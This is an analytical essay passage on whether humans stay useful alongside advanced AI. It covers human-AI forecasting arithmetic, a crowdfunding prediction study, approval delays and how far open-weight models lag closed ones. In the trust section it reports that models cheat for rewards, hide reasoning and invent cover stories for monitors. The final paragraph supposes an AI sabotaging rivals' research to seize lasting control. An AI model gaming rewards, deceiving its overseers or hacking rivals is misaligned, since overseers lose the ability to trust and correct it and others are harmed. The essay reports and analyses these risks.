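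This defense was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes it as one of the techniques now driving rapid progress. If developers use it to train AI on longer and longer projects, the rewards will come later, and it will be harder to tell which systems have only short-term goals.

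### When a human partner stops helping

Chess is a test case for whether people add anything to a powerful AI. During the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would be superfluous. Gwern writes that by 2018, human partners no longer added anything to AI play. He expects a similar pattern in other fields, where people will still contribute a little for a few years after AI overtakes them and will add nothing after that.

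Some arithmetic shows how a useful partner can become useless. Suppose an AI and a person estimate the same quantity, with independent errors. The AI's typical error is 1 and the person's is x. The variances of their errors add, so a simple average of the two estimates has a typical error of

√(1 + x²) / 2.

This is less than 1 only if x is below √3, or about 1.7. A team that knows how accurate each member is can give the better estimate more weight. With the best possible weights, the typical error is

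x / √(1 + x²).

| Person's error, compared with the AI's | Team's error, simple average | Team's error, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2 times | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 4 times | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 5.02 | 0.995 |

Combining a person's prediction with the AI's always helps if the two are given the best weights, but a person whose errors are ten times as large as the AI's reduces the error by only half a percent. If the two predictions are weighted equally instead, the error is five times as large as the AI's alone.

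Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found something similar in business judgment. They chose 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. So did 346 managers, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects without using any technology. The table shows how well each ranking matched the amounts finally raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

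| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| All the managers, pooled | 0.19 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor and best model, combined | 0.67 |
| Best model and another strong model, combined | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor made the best model's ranking worse, while adding another model improved it slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who makes the final decision worsens the results of a more accurate AI.

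The managers did much better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that actually raised the most. The leading models did about as well, while the figure for the best investor's top five was only 50%. Most of the managers' mistakes seem to have been about mediocre projects, which matter little to someone looking for a few big successes.

The test was small, and Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings afterward, so nobody worked with an AI or could question its reasoning. But working with an AI may not help much either. The researchers cite an experiment in which language models changed how people thought about strategic problems without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

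Barak and Edelman could accept all of this, because chess games and crowdfunding campaigns end quickly and have clear results. Testing their claim about strategy would require much longer contests in which rivals respond to each other's moves. Csaszar and colleagues recommend studying both longer time spans and rivals' responses.

People also still do some short-term work better than AI. The research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In jobs like these, a person can do the parts the AI does badly, which may help far more than averaging two answers to the same question.

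### Waiting for approval

A human chief executive also takes time to make decisions. Suppose the AI engineers in both companies need four hours to try an idea. If the human chief executive then spends 20 hours reviewing the result before approving the next idea, the human-led company tries one idea a day. The AI chief executive needs only a few minutes for the same review, so its company tries nearly six.

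The human could review only every tenth idea. The average round would then take six hours, and the company would try four ideas a day. But nine-tenths of the ideas would go ahead without human review.

How much harm a delay does depends on how often the work needs a human decision. A company that decides once a year whether to enter a new market loses little by taking a day over it, but a day is too long to wait during a cyberattack. Barak and Edelman's division of labor works best if people choose the strategy and leave the details to AI, but then they must be able to trust the AI with them.

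### Helpers that people can't trust

An unreliable AI assistant wastes time because someone has to find its mistakes, and one that secretly favors the other side may be worse than none. Barak and Edelman reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding a lock's combination may take thousands of tries, but checking it takes only one. They suggest that AI could help people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. If a simple program can check the proof, people don't need to trust the AI that wrote it.

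This is a good answer for work that people can check, but by Barak and Edelman's own definition, nobody can fully check a long-term strategy in advance. The human chief executive would therefore have the most trouble telling whether an AI adviser was honest about strategy, the part of the job that people are supposed to keep.

An AI may also learn to satisfy a test without doing the work well. Barak and Edelman acknowledge this problem but expect engineers to be able to deal with it. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources, reports that more capable models are getting better at cheating for rewards. Researchers say the most advanced models inside the labs sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

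People facing a hostile AI might have to choose between a capable assistant and a trustworthy one. Copies of the hostile AI would match its abilities but might share its aims. An older model might be safer but less capable.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Most people can't get AI much better than the best open-weight model and whatever companies choose to sell. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't easily take it away. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a public closed model first reached the same score as today's best open ones. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index of ability.

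Other estimates cover only cybersecurity, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and one from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight models compared | Skill | Time behind the best public closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, average from January 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |
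| Amazon Ergo (American), December 2026 | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag AISI found depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cybersecurity problems, and was level with one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

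Leading companies can be closer to each other than that. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The next month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was 8 points above Gemini 4 Argon, the same as the average gap between open and closed models.

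All these comparisons use public models. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful unreleased models, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the companies do, the AI available to everyone else could fall much further behind, and outsiders would struggle to tell how far. Employees would still have the strongest models, but Mills's sources say those are also the hardest to control.

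### What a lead of months is worth

If the longest task that AI can complete doubles every D months, the leading model can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a model L months behind can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. The table shows how this ratio would change if progress were twice as fast.

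| Lead | Ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2.75 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6.5 months | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 21 |

A gap that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. But rivals could also catch up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If this trend and the one for closed models continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is uncertain, because Raschka's figures show that major open models have generally been two to six months behind at launch since 2024, with no clear sign that the gap is narrowing.

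The value of a lead also depends on the task. According to Mozilla, open and closed models can both handle tasks that take less than eight hours, so the leader gains little on those. On tasks near the limit of what AI can do, a lead of a few months may change the result completely. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

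A rival that is months behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Better models elsewhere would protect those users only if someone used the models to deliver the fixes sooner.

To turn a short lead into lasting control, an AI would have to stop its rivals from catching up. A three-month lead is too short to build many factories or an army, however good the designs are. It might be long enough to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their research, since that involves much less waiting.
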